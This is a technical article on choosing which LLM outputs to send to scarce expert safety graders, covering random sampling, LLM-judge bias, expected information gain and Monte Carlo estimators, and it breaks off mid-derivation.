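# Choosing Which Prompts to Evaluate When Human Safety Labels Are Scarce

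## The grading problem and what the labels are for

Developers and outside auditors test the safety of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, mostly by sending it prompts and grading its replies. Sending prompts is easy, but grading is harder because it often takes a specialist to tell whether a reply about drug doses, self-harm or laboratory chemistry is dangerous. Specialists have time to grade only a small share of the replies, so someone has to choose which ones they see. Statisticians study such choices as part of experimental design, and machine-learning researchers call the process active testing when it is used to choose test items.

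One example will serve throughout. An evaluator has 10,000 prompts and has run the target model, the model whose safety is in question, once on each. The prompts and their outputs make up the pool. The budget pays for 400 safety labels. A safety label is an expert's judgement of one output, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. If experts graded everything, the evaluator would know the failure rate exactly:

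$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

Here $N$ is 10,000 and $y_i$ is the label of output $i$. In practice, 9,600 of the labels stay unknown. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets up the problem in the same way, with a fixed pool, a budget much smaller than the pool, and an estimate that should be as close as possible to what full grading would give. Real evaluations can be much like this. For *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 outputs, 5% of the total, and an automatic grader labelled the rest.

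### What expert labels cost, and why a judge does not replace them

Label prices vary widely. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) assumes five minutes per medical label at $500 an hour, a rate based on work with oncologists. That comes to about $42 a label, or about $16,700 for the 400 labels in the example and $417,000 for the whole pool. Graduate trainees cost less. *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5,324 ratings of mental-health replies took 218 hours and cost $10,528, about $2 a rating. That total includes $4,000 spent on calibrating experts, writing the manual and training reviewers before the main grading began. At $2 a rating, an evaluator might grade all 10,000 outputs, and choosing among them would matter much less. Some fields, however, have no such supply of graders. For *FUSE*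 (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, three specialists in chemical and biological safety scored only a hundred items each.

An automatic judge, a second language model instructed to grade the first, is much cheaper than human labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, crowd workers cost about 8 cents per comment, while GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Long outputs cost more to judge, but the evaluator can still afford a judge score for every output in the pool.

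A judge's mistakes may not cancel out, even over a large pool. For example, a hypothetical judge might miss 30% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flag 3% of safe ones. If 200 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, it would catch 140 of them and flag 294 safe ones, so the measured failure rate would be 4.3% when the true rate is 2%. Running the judge on a million more prompts of the same kind would give 4.3% again. An evaluator who knew the two error rates could correct for them, but learning them takes expert labels. Unell and colleagues start from this circular problem, in which people use judges to reduce human grading but then need human grading to check the judges' accuracy.

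In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a judge agreed with clinicians about as closely as the clinicians agreed with one another, but establishing this took 1,350 clinician ratings, and the result concerns suicide risk alone. A judge may also rank outputs in roughly the right order but get the level wrong, as in *FUSE*, where the judge scored 18 to 24 points above the experts on a 100-point scale. Such a judge can help an evaluator choose which outputs experts should rate, but its scores are a poor basis for estimating the failure rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, argues for this division of labour, with expert ratings as the quantity to estimate and judge ratings as auxiliary data, because even high agreement between the two does not show that they measure the same thing.

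### Three aims that call for different prompts

How the evaluator should use 400 labels depends on what the labels are for. Suppose that, unknown to the evaluator so far, 500 of the prompts ask about drug doses, and the target model fails on 100 of those and on 100 of the other 9,500. The overall failure rate is 2%, but the rate is 20% on the dosing prompts and about 1% on the rest.

One aim is to estimate the failure rate of the whole pool, which consists mostly of ordinary prompts that rarely fail. For this, the evaluator needs labels that can be used to estimate the overall rate.

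Another aim is to learn which kinds of prompt cause failures. A random sample of 400 prompts would contain about 20 dosing prompts with about four failures among them, too few to tell a 20% failure rate from 10% or 30%. An evaluator with this aim would want many more labels for dosing prompts, enough for other kinds to allow a comparison, and few for any kind where the model's behaviour is already clear.

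The last aim is to find as many unsafe outputs as possible, perhaps to fix them one by one. An evaluator who knew about the dosing prompts would use all 400 labels on them and find about 80 failures, compared with about eight in a random draw. But 80 out of 400 would overestimate the overall failure rate by a factor of ten, and the evaluator would not have examined any of the other 9,500 prompts.

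Researchers in several fields have made these distinctions before. *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes "active surveying", which chooses items to label in order to predict the proportion of a class, from "active search", which chooses them to find as many members of the class as possible. It derives a different optimal policy for each. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) separates active search from active learning, which uses labels to reduce a predictive model's error. One search rule in that paper always selects the item most likely to be positive, which is sensible for collecting positives but a bad way to find the model's errors. Engineers who test aircraft and cars make similar distinctions. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical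 Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, and it links the last to acceptance and certification.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) shows how much the aims can differ. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 5,694 prompts, first five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each, and an automatic judge graded the answers. The share of unsafe responses barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response roughly doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Thirty times the computation therefore did almost nothing for the first aim, estimating the share of unsafe responses, but helped greatly with the third, finding prompts that can fail. The paper also trained a model to rank the prompts that had produced no unsafe responses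 in the first five runs. In the top tenth of the ranking, 40.8% later failed at least once, compared with 16.0% of all such prompts, so treating the top tenth as a representative sample would have overstated the share of these prompts that fail by more than a factor of two.

The same experiment also bears on the example, which has one output per prompt. A safe label shows only that one answer was safe, not that the prompt always gets a safe answer. The failure rate here describes only the 10,000 existing outputs.

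The methods that follow serve the first two aims, estimating the failure rate and learning where failures come from. These aims conflict to some extent because the prompts most useful for learning the causes of failure are seldom a representative sample of the pool, so an evaluator who picks them has to correct the estimate afterwards.

### Uniform random sampling

Any more elaborate scheme has to beat simple random sampling, in which the evaluator draws $n$ outputs with equal probability and reports the share that the experts call unsafe. This estimate has no bias, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate. The estimate from the invented judge above has a bias of 2.3 percentage points, and the estimate from dosing prompts alone has a bias of 18 points.

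An estimate without bias can still be far off in any single draw. Variance measures how widely it scatters around its own average, as the mean squared distance from that average. A single random label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ independent labels divides the variance by $n$. The square root brings it back to the scale of the rate itself and gives the standard error, the typical size of the miss:

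$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose the evaluator uses 200 of the 400 labels to estimate the failure rate and keeps the rest for studying causes. If the true rate is 2%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98 / 200}$, or 0.99 percentage points, which is about half the rate itself. The experts would find four unsafe outputs on average, but two or six would not be unusual, so the evaluator might well report 1% or 3%.

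A rate of 2% is realistic to plan for. Broadwater and Broadwater measured 7.5% for Qwen and 0.63% for Gemma 3n E4B on the same prompts, and the formula gives the following for those rates.

| True failure rate | Unsafe outputs expected in 200 labels | Standard error, 200 labels | Standard error, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63% | 1.3 | 0.56 points (89% of the rate) | 0.40 points (63%) |
| 2% | 4 | 0.99 points (49%) | 0.70 points (35%) |
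| 7.5% | 15 | 1.86 points (25%) | 1.32 points (18%) |

The rarer the failures, the larger the standard error is relative to the failure rate, and a sample with no failures would not show that the rate is zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels. To bring it down to a tenth of a 2% rate, the evaluator would need 4,900 labels by the formula. The number is actually about 3,300, because the formula ignores how much of the pool a large sample drawn without repeats uses up. (With 400 labels out of 10,000, this changes the standard error by only 2%.) Both numbers are far over the budget, which is the reason to look at better ways of selecting prompts, including stratified sampling, which draws separately from different groups of prompts.

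Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. In the example, it is about 1.0 squared percentage points for 200 random expert labels. For the invented judge it is 5.5, nearly all of it from bias, so 200 expert labels do better than 10,000 judge scores. A better judge could do better than the expert labels, since a bias of half a percentage point adds only 0.25. Unell and colleagues argue that when labels are very few, accepting some bias can be worthwhile because high variance makes an unbiased estimate practically uninformative. This tradeoff is hard to judge in safety work because the size of the bias is usually unknown.

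### Beliefs, entropy and disagreement

The second aim needs a way to describe what the evaluator believes and how a label changes it. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing some data, and a posterior is the updated set afterward. Suppose the evaluator's prior is that the dosing prompts fail either 1% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. An expert then grades one randomly chosen dosing output as unsafe. That label is twenty times as likely under the higher rate, so the posterior probability of the higher rate is 20/21, or about 95%. A safe grade would have lowered it only from 50% to 45%.

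Entropy turns the amount of uncertainty into a number. For a question with two possible answers, one of which has probability $q$, it is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question, and a certainty has none. The evaluator's uncertainty about the dosing prompts starts at one bit and falls to 0.28 bits after the unsafe label. The formula applies to labels too. The label of an output drawn at random from a pool with a 2% failure rate has an entropy of 0.14 bits, since the evaluator can guess "safe" and nearly always be right.

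Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as labels come in. Uncertainty about the failure rate of the dosing prompts is of this kind, since fifty labels would settle whether the rate is nearer 1% or 20%. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however many labels the evaluator collects, and in safety grading much of it comes from experts who hold different standards. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot replies after a shared calibration session. On whether a reply made its limits clear, one psychiatrist gave 2 out of 5 to 92% of the replies, including 96% of those a colleague had rated 4. In interviews, it emerged that the strict psychiatrist gave high marks only to a reply that reminded the user it came from an AI and not a professional, while a more lenient colleague was content if it did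 not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

More ratings from these two would show more precisely how often they disagree, but would not reduce the disagreement. If half of all experts would call a certain output unsafe, the next expert's verdict has one bit of entropy, even after a hundred labels. The verdict on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, where the evaluator has no idea what experts would say, also starts at one bit, but a few labels on similar prompts might remove nearly all of it. A rule that picked prompts by the entropy of their labels would rank the two cases equally.

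## Expected information gain for a safety label

To tell these two cases apart, an evaluator can score each prompt by how much its label should reveal about something beyond the label itself. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed such a measure in his 1956 paper *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*. He intended it for experiments run to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision, which fits the aim of learning where failures come from. The measure starts from a prior and uses entropy to quantify how much uncertainty an experiment removes. Nobody knows the result in advance, so it averages over the possible results. Statisticians now call this average the expected information gain (EIG).

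In safety grading, the experiment consists of asking an expert to grade the output of a prompt $x$, and the result is the label $y$. The unknown, $\theta$, is usually the set of parameters of a surrogate, a cheap statistical model that predicts what label an expert would give. A surrogate might, for instance, combine the topic of a prompt with the judge score of its output, and its parameters would be the weights on each. The EIG of grading $x$ is the entropy of $\theta$ now, minus the entropy that will remain on average once the label is in:

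$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[\theta] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[\theta \mid y, x]\big]$$

In the earlier dosing example, where the failure rate is 1% or 20% with equal odds, an unsafe label reduces the evaluator's uncertainty from one bit to 0.28 bits, while a safe label reduces it only to 0.99 bits. The chance of an unsafe label is 10.5%, the average of the two rates, so the average remaining entropy is 0.92 bits and the EIG is 0.08 bits. One label provides little information on average because most dosing outputs are safe at either rate.

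### From parameters to labels

Computed this way, the EIG takes a lot of work. The evaluator would have to update the surrogate once for each possible label of each prompt, or 20,000 times for a pool of 10,000. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut:

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid y, x)}{p(\theta)} = \frac{p(y \mid \theta, x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

On the left is the factor by which a label changes the probability of a parameter value. On the right is the factor by which knowing the parameter value changes the probability of the label. The average logarithm of the left side, over all pairs of $\theta$ and $y$, is the expected drop in uncertainty about the parameters. The average logarithm of the right side is the expected drop in uncertainty about the label. The two averages must be equal, so

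$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = H[y \mid x] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid \theta, x]\big]$$

The EIG is the uncertainty about the label minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the parameters $\theta$ were known. The derivation assumes that picking a prompt does not by itself change the evaluator's beliefs about $\theta$.

In the dosing example, a label with a 10.5% chance of being unsafe has an entropy of 0.48 bits. If the evaluator knew the failure rate, the entropy would be 0.08 bits at 1% and 0.72 bits at 20%, which average 0.40 bits. The difference is 0.08 bits, which matches the earlier calculation.

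Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this rearrangement to choose training data for classifiers. It uses the entropy of a yes-or-no label, which is easy to calculate, instead of the entropy of a posterior over many parameters, which usually is not. It also allows every candidate to be scored with the same posterior. They called the score Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, and active learning researchers still use that name for the EIG when the unknown is the model's parameters.

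In practice, the evaluator takes a number of draws from the posterior, each of them one plausible setting of the surrogate's parameters. If draw $s$ gives the output a probability $p_s(x)$ of being unsafe, and there are $S$ draws, then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx h\!\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p_s(x)\right) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} h\big(p_s(x)\big)$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no question, in bits. The formula is $h$ of the average probability, minus the average of $h$.

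### Three prompts

The formula can now score the disputed output and the unfamiliar kind of prompt described earlier, along with a routine prompt.

| Prompt | Failure probability in the draws | Entropy of the label | Average entropy with parameters known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 0.5 in every draw | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.1 in half, 0.9 in half | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
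| Routine | 0.01 in every draw | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Predictive entropy, the entropy of the label alone, does not distinguish the unfamiliar prompt from the disputed output, but judged by EIG, only the unfamiliar prompt is worth grading. Its label would make one half of the draws more plausible than the other, whereas a label for the disputed output would leave all the draws as plausible as before.

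Selecting by predictive entropy works when the noise in the results is the same for every input, because the term that EIG subtracts is then a constant and both scores give the same ranking. Statisticians developed the entropy rule for regression problems of that kind. With yes-or-no labels, the noise varies from item to item, and Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations in which the entropy rule repeatedly selected points near the boundary between classes or in noisy regions.

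The routine prompt's EIG of zero means only that all the draws agree, and they can agree on a wrong number. If the surrogate cannot represent what makes an output dangerous, every draw may give 0.01 for an output that three experts in ten would call unsafe. The EIG would still be zero, and the evaluator would have no reason to grade the output.

### One round of adaptive grading

An evaluator usually starts with a small random batch, perhaps 40 of the 400 labels, to train the surrogate. In each later round, the evaluator fits the surrogate to all the labels so far, takes draws from its posterior, and uses them to compute the EIG of every ungraded prompt. (A rule for scoring ungraded prompts, such as EIG, is called an acquisition function.) An expert then grades the output for the highest-scoring prompt.

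Suppose the surrogate leaves open whether experts will fail a reply that states a correct dose but omits a warning. Half the draws give such replies a 0.9 probability of being unsafe and the other half give 0.1, as with the unfamiliar prompt. An expert then grades one of these replies as unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the combined weight of the draws that gave 0.9 rises from 50% to 90%. A second label on the same kind of reply would have an EIG of only 0.21 bits, down from 0.53, and another kind of prompt may well now have a higher EIG. Selection by EIG therefore spreads labels over different kinds of prompt without a separate rule, as long as the evaluator updates the surrogate after each label.

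The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) cautions that the update should cover every parameter of the model, including those the evaluator has no interest in. Otherwise, later choices ignore part of what the earlier labels showed. With full updates, the expected gains of the separate rounds add up to the expected gain of the whole series.

### What the highest score guarantees

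If the surrogate is correct, the prompt with the highest EIG is the best one to label next, but only in the sense that no other prompt is expected to leave less entropy in $\theta$.

A label reduces uncertainty only on average. In the example of the missing warnings, suppose the second expert grades a similar reply as safe. The weights return to half and half, and the uncertainty rises from 0.47 bits to one bit. The label was still worth collecting, since an unsafe grade was much more likely and would have removed most of the remaining uncertainty.

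The guarantee also covers only one step. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether experts would give two outputs the same grade, and each output is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, independently of the other. Learning one label doesn't change the probability that the grades match, so both prompts have an EIG of zero, even though the two labels together would answer the question. Finding the best set of labels is computationally intractable in general. Houlsby and colleagues accept the step-by-step method as an approximation and cite theoretical results showing that it can come close to the optimum.

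The condition that the surrogate is correct matters most for safety grading. The calculation takes both the possible labels and their probabilities from the surrogate, so errors in the surrogate carry over into the score. Rainforth and colleagues consider this dependence arguably unavoidable, since any such method has to reason about uncollected data. They concede, however, that simpler rules of thumb can work better when no accurate model is available.

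### Choosing the unknown

So far the unknown has been the surrogate's parameters, but Rainforth and colleagues note that an EIG can be defined for almost any quantity, including future predictions. The choice of quantity can greatly change the ranking of prompts. Suppose the pool contains the 500 dosing prompts and 20 prompts about anaesthetics for animals. For each group, the evaluator believes the failure rate is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, and treats the two rates as independent.

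If the evaluator wants to learn the surrogate's parameters, a label from either group has an EIG of 0.08 bits, so EIG favours neither group. But a random prompt from the pool is 25 times as likely to be about doses as about animal anaesthetics. If the evaluator wants to predict the label of a random prompt, a dosing label is therefore expected to provide 25 times as much information. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) proposes a score of the second type, EPIG, because uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about predictions.

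If the unknown is the failure rate of the whole pool, the gap widens again. The dosing group has 25 times as much influence on that rate, and variance goes with the square, so a dosing label removes 625 times as much variance. Variance is the better yardstick here because entropy takes no account of distance. A rate that is either 1% or 20% has one bit of entropy, and so does a rate that is either 1% or 1.1%. (For beliefs in the shape of a bell curve the distinction disappears, since entropy then rises and falls with variance.)

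*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the average score over a test set as the unknown and selects the inputs that most reduce its variance. Its surrogate model, a Gaussian process, predicts each input's score and how the scores of different inputs vary together. It can learn these relationships from other models' scores on the same test. In this setup, the remaining variance depends on which inputs the evaluator has graded, not on the grades, so the evaluator can choose all the inputs before grading starts. To find failures, *ProEval* uses a different rule that favours inputs with a high predicted failure score or high uncertainty.

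An evaluator can also treat some parameters as irrelevant. For example, a surrogate may need a parameter for one grader's strictness to predict that grader's labels, even though the evaluator does not want to use labels to measure it. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of their score that averages over such nuisance parameters before taking the entropies. If the split between 0.1 and 0.9 for the unfamiliar prompt came entirely from the grader's strictness, this version would reduce the prompt's score from 0.53 bits to zero.

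### Building the model from a language model

Calculating EIG requires a joint model, which consists of a prior over the unknown and the probability of each label given the unknown. When the unknown is hard to express in numbers, a language model can supply both. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) does this for 20 Questions, in which a questioner has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or thing.

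At each turn, the language model lists about 15 hypotheses that fit the answers so far and proposes 15 questions. It then gives the probability of each answer to each question under each hypothesis. The program uses these probabilities to calculate each question's EIG and asks the question with the highest. In one example from the paper, the model tries to identify a famous man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European has an EIG of 0.80, because knowing who he is would reduce uncertainty about the answer from 0.97 to 0.17. The question of whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal resembles the disputed output. Its answer is almost as uncertain (0.89), but knowing his identity would reduce that only to 0.88, so the EIG is 0.01.

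Much of the design deals with the language model's unreliable beliefs. Rainforth (2026) gives an example in *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design*, a set of slides on the method. Asked 200 independent times to name a person known for contributions to the arts and not to science, a model gave only six different names, and 93 of its answers were Vincent van Gogh. Choudhury and colleagues therefore ask for a varied list of hypotheses all at once, weight them equally, and discard any under which an answer already received had a probability below 20%.

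They also use the model's probabilities for answers rather than its probabilities for hypotheses. A language model's probabilities do not follow Bayes' rule, so the two choices lead to different joint models. Entropy is a sensible measure of uncertainty over answers because they come from a short list, whereas a hypothesis can be a paragraph long. Safety labels suit this approach well because they take only two values.

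The paper tested six language models on three sets of 100 targets, and it also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-72B, with standard errors of up to five points:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| Predictive entropy in place of EIG | 85% | 59% | 51% |
| Probabilities for hypotheses, not answers | 68% | 34% | 39% |
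| Model picks the question it judges best | 61% | 39% | 40% |
| No check of hypotheses against past answers | 46% | 26% | 24% |
| Plain prompting | 45% | 32% | 32% |

EIG beat predictive entropy in all 18 combinations of model and target set, by 13 points on average. Leaving out the check on hypotheses reduced performance far more, putting Qwen at about the level of plain prompting or below. This suggests that the quality of the surrogate's beliefs may matter more than the choice between EIG and predictive entropy.

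In a second test, the questioner asked a user five multiple-choice questions to learn their taste in films, then recommended ten films. Selecting questions by predictive entropy gave no improvement over plain prompting, while EIG led to better-rated recommendations. The paper illustrates the difference with a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to guess but has no bearing on films. Language models played the users and rated the films, and they also gave the answers in 20 Questions, so neither test shows how well the method works with human answers. The advantage persisted when the questioner and the answerer were different models.

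Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, had less success with their own implementation of BED-LLM. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it beat plain prompting on plants but did substantially worse on animals. It also took 25 to 36 times as long across their tests. They counted a game as won only if the questioner named the target within its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues took the questioner's best guess at the end, which may account for some of the difference in results.

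To use the method for safety grading, an evaluator could replace the hidden animal with a statement such as "the target model gives unsafe doses to users who claim to be nurses". The questions would be prompts from the pool, and the answers would be expert labels. The 20% cut-off suits questions with clear answers, but it would not work here, because a single unsafe label on a dosing prompt would eliminate every hypothesis with a failure rate below 20%, including the hypothesis that the model fails on such prompts 10% of the time. The evaluator would have to reweight the hypotheses by Bayes' rule instead, so that an unlikely label makes a hypothesis less probable without ruling it out.

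## Computing the information gain and what it costs

The formula for computing EIG from posterior draws is short because a safety label has only a few possible values. Scientists also use EIG in pharmacology and engineering, where experiments often produce continuous measurements, which make the calculation much slower. Researchers have developed many methods to speed it up, but an evaluator collecting safety labels can skip most of them.

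### An average inside a logarithm

Written as a single average, the EIG of grading prompt $x$ is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, y}\big[\log p(y \mid \theta, x) - \log p(y \mid x)\big], \qquad p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta'}\big[p(y \mid \theta', x)\big]$$

The surrogate gives the first term directly. The second term requires the overall probability of the label, which is an average over all parameter values. EIG therefore contains an average of the logarithm of another average.

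The obvious approach is to estimate both averages from random draws, a technique called Monte Carlo. The evaluator draws a parameter setting $\theta_k$, simulates a label $y_k$ from it, then draws $M$ fresh settings $\theta_{k,m}$ and averages the probabilities that they give to $y_k$. Repeating this $K$ times gives the nested Monte Carlo estimate:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p(y_k \mid \theta_k, x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y_k \mid \theta_{k,m}, x)\right)\right]$$

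The inner average is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. A logarithm falls more steeply below any point than it rises above it, so an inner average that is too low reduces the logarithm by more than one that is too high by the same amount increases it. Because the formula subtracts this logarithm, the EIG estimate is too high on average. For the unfamiliar prompt in the earlier table, whose true EIG is 0.53 bits, nested Monte Carlo with one inner draw gives 1.27 bits on average, more than the one bit that a yes-or-no label can carry. With ten inner draws, it gives 0.58 bits.

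Increasing $K$ does not remove this bias. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues (2018) show in *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/K + 1/M^2$, where the first term is from variance and the second from squared bias. For a total computation of $T = KM$, the best split makes both terms shrink at the same rate, with $K$ growing as $T^{2/3}$ and $M$ as $T^{1/3}$. The squared error then falls as $T^{-2/3}$, so the typical error falls as $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ in ordinary Monte Carlo. Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes a thousand times the computation instead of a hundred.

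### Labels that can be enumerated

With safe and unsafe as the only outcomes, nobody needs to simulate labels. The evaluator can go through both outcomes, weight each by its probability, and use the same $S$ posterior draws throughout. The same works for a severity scale with $C$ grades. If draw $s$ gives grade $c$ the probability $p_{s,c}(x)$, and $\bar p_c(x)$ is the average over draws, then

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x) \approx -\sum_{c=1}^{C} \bar p_c(x)\log \bar p_c(x) + \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_{s,c}(x)\log p_{s,c}(x)$$

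With two grades, this estimator is the formula given earlier. Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues derived it for any experiment with a finite number of outcomes and showed that its error falls at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate.

In the running example, 10,000 prompts and 100 draws require a million probabilities per round. If the surrogate is a logistic regression on 1,000 numbers per prompt, that takes about a billion multiplications, roughly a second's work for a laptop. Even a severity scale from 0 to 100 has only 101 outcomes, so enumeration remains practical. (Scoring several prompts jointly is another matter, since ten yes-or-no labels have 1,024 possible combinations.)

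Enumeration removes the nesting only if the surrogate directly gives the probability of a label once the unknown is fixed. If the evaluator wants to learn about something else, such as the pool's failure rate, they must also average over the surrogate's parameters, which puts a second average back inside the logarithm. With yes-or-no labels, the evaluator can often avoid this too. For example, to calculate how much one prompt's label would reveal about another's, they can use the draws to estimate the probability of each of the four label combinations. This takes about half a billion multiplications for 10,000 candidates and 500 target prompts.

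The enumerated estimate still has a small bias, because it applies the curved entropy function $h$ to an average over a limited number of draws. Let $p$ be the true average probability and $\hat p$ its estimate from $S$ independent draws. A second-order expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[h(\hat p)] \approx h(p) + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$$

In nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits), $h''(p)$ equals $-1/(p(1-p))$. The variance of $\hat p$ is $\mathrm{Var}(p_s)/S$, where $\mathrm{Var}(p_s)$ measures how much the draws disagree. The other half of the formula, the average of the entropies, has no bias, so the score as a whole is off by about

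$$-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_s)}{2S\,p(1-p)} \text{ nats}$$

The estimate is therefore slightly too low, whereas the nested Monte Carlo estimate is too high. For the unfamiliar prompt with 100 draws, the shortfall is 0.0032 nats, or about 0.005 bits out of 0.53. The same expansion shows that the EIG is about $\mathrm{Var}(p_s)/(2p(1-p))$ when the draws do not disagree too widely. In that case, the bias lowers every score by about 1% and hardly affects the ranking.

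### Choosing the highest of 10,000 scores

Random error is more harmful. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 prompts for which one plausible parameter setting in twenty gives a 0.9 probability that the output is unsafe, and the others give 0.01. Each prompt has a true EIG of 0.20 bits. About five of 100 draws should give 0.9, but the number varies by chance, so the score varies too, with a standard deviation of 0.07 bits. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of the 1,000 prompts would typically have 13 such draws and a score of 0.41 bits, twice its true EIG. It would probably rank above a prompt whose true EIG was 0.35 bits.

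Choosing the prompt with the highest score therefore partly selects for scores that are too high by chance, and this effect grows with the size of the pool. It most favors prompts on which only a few draws differ from the rest.

Using the same draws for every prompt helps preserve the order of similar prompts, because their errors are then similar. Rescoring the 200 highest-scoring prompts with 5,000 fresh draws each helps more. This requires computing another million probabilities and cuts the standard deviation to about 0.01 bits. Reusing the old draws would carry over some of the random error that helped put those prompts at the top.

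*Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models* (Dinkel, Ana and colleagues, 2026) automates this idea for engineering simulations. Its algorithm adds eight draws at a time, shared by all candidates, and drops a candidate when the estimated probability that it is worse than the current leader exceeds 99% three times in a row. On a test problem with ten candidates, the algorithm found the best one in all 1,000 runs. It needed about a hundredth of the simulations used by an older estimator that put equal effort into every candidate. The problems studied had at most fifteen candidates, so the saving on a pool of 10,000 could be quite different.

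With nested Monte Carlo, bias can also disturb the ranking. Dinkel and colleagues found that the bias usually grows with the true EIG, which widens the gaps between candidates and makes the best one easier to identify. But Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) show an example in which the bias hides the true maximum, in their survey *Optimal experimental design*. That example measured information about only some of the parameters, which may explain the difference. More draws or less bias would not help if the surrogate itself were wrong. Saravanan, Knowles and colleagues (2026) found in *DiffBED* that maximising EIG can then favour meaningless experiments.

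### Judgements with too many outcomes

Sometimes an evaluator wants more than a grade. An expert might write a paragraph about what is wrong with a reply, or estimate how many milligrams a suggested dose is above the safe limit. The evaluator can sort such answers into a few categories and then enumerate the categories. If sorting would lose too much information, the evaluator needs a faster alternative to nested estimation.

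Nested Monte Carlo computes a new inner average for every simulated result, which is wasteful because similar results have similar probabilities. Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) avoid this waste in *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design* by using variational methods, which fit one function $q$ that approximates the unknown distribution for all results at once. The total number of draws is then the number used to fit $q$ plus the number used to average, rather than their product.

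If results come from some distribution, no other distribution gives them a higher log-probability on average, and this determines whether such an estimate is too high or too low. One method replaces $p(y \mid x)$, the overall distribution of results, with $q$. This makes the logarithm too low on average, and because the formula subtracts it, the estimate is an upper bound on the EIG. Another method uses the fact that EIG is also the average of $\log p(\theta \mid y, x) - \log p(\theta)$, and replaces the posterior with $q$. This formula adds the logarithm that is too low, so the estimate is a lower bound. The evaluator improves $q$ by lowering the upper bound or raising the lower one. If $q$ can match the true distribution, the error falls at the ordinary rate of $T^{-1/2}$. Otherwise the estimate converges to a wrong value. A third method avoids this by using $q$ only to decide where to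 take the inner draws of nested Monte Carlo, so that more draws can make up for an imperfect $q$.

The contrastive bound, from Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Stochastic Gradient Approach to Designing Bayesian-Optimal Experiments*, changes one detail of nested Monte Carlo. It puts $\theta_0$, the setting that generated the simulated result, into the inner average along with $L$ other draws:

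$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid \theta_0, x)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(y \mid \theta_\ell, x)}\right] \le \mathrm{EIG}(x)$$

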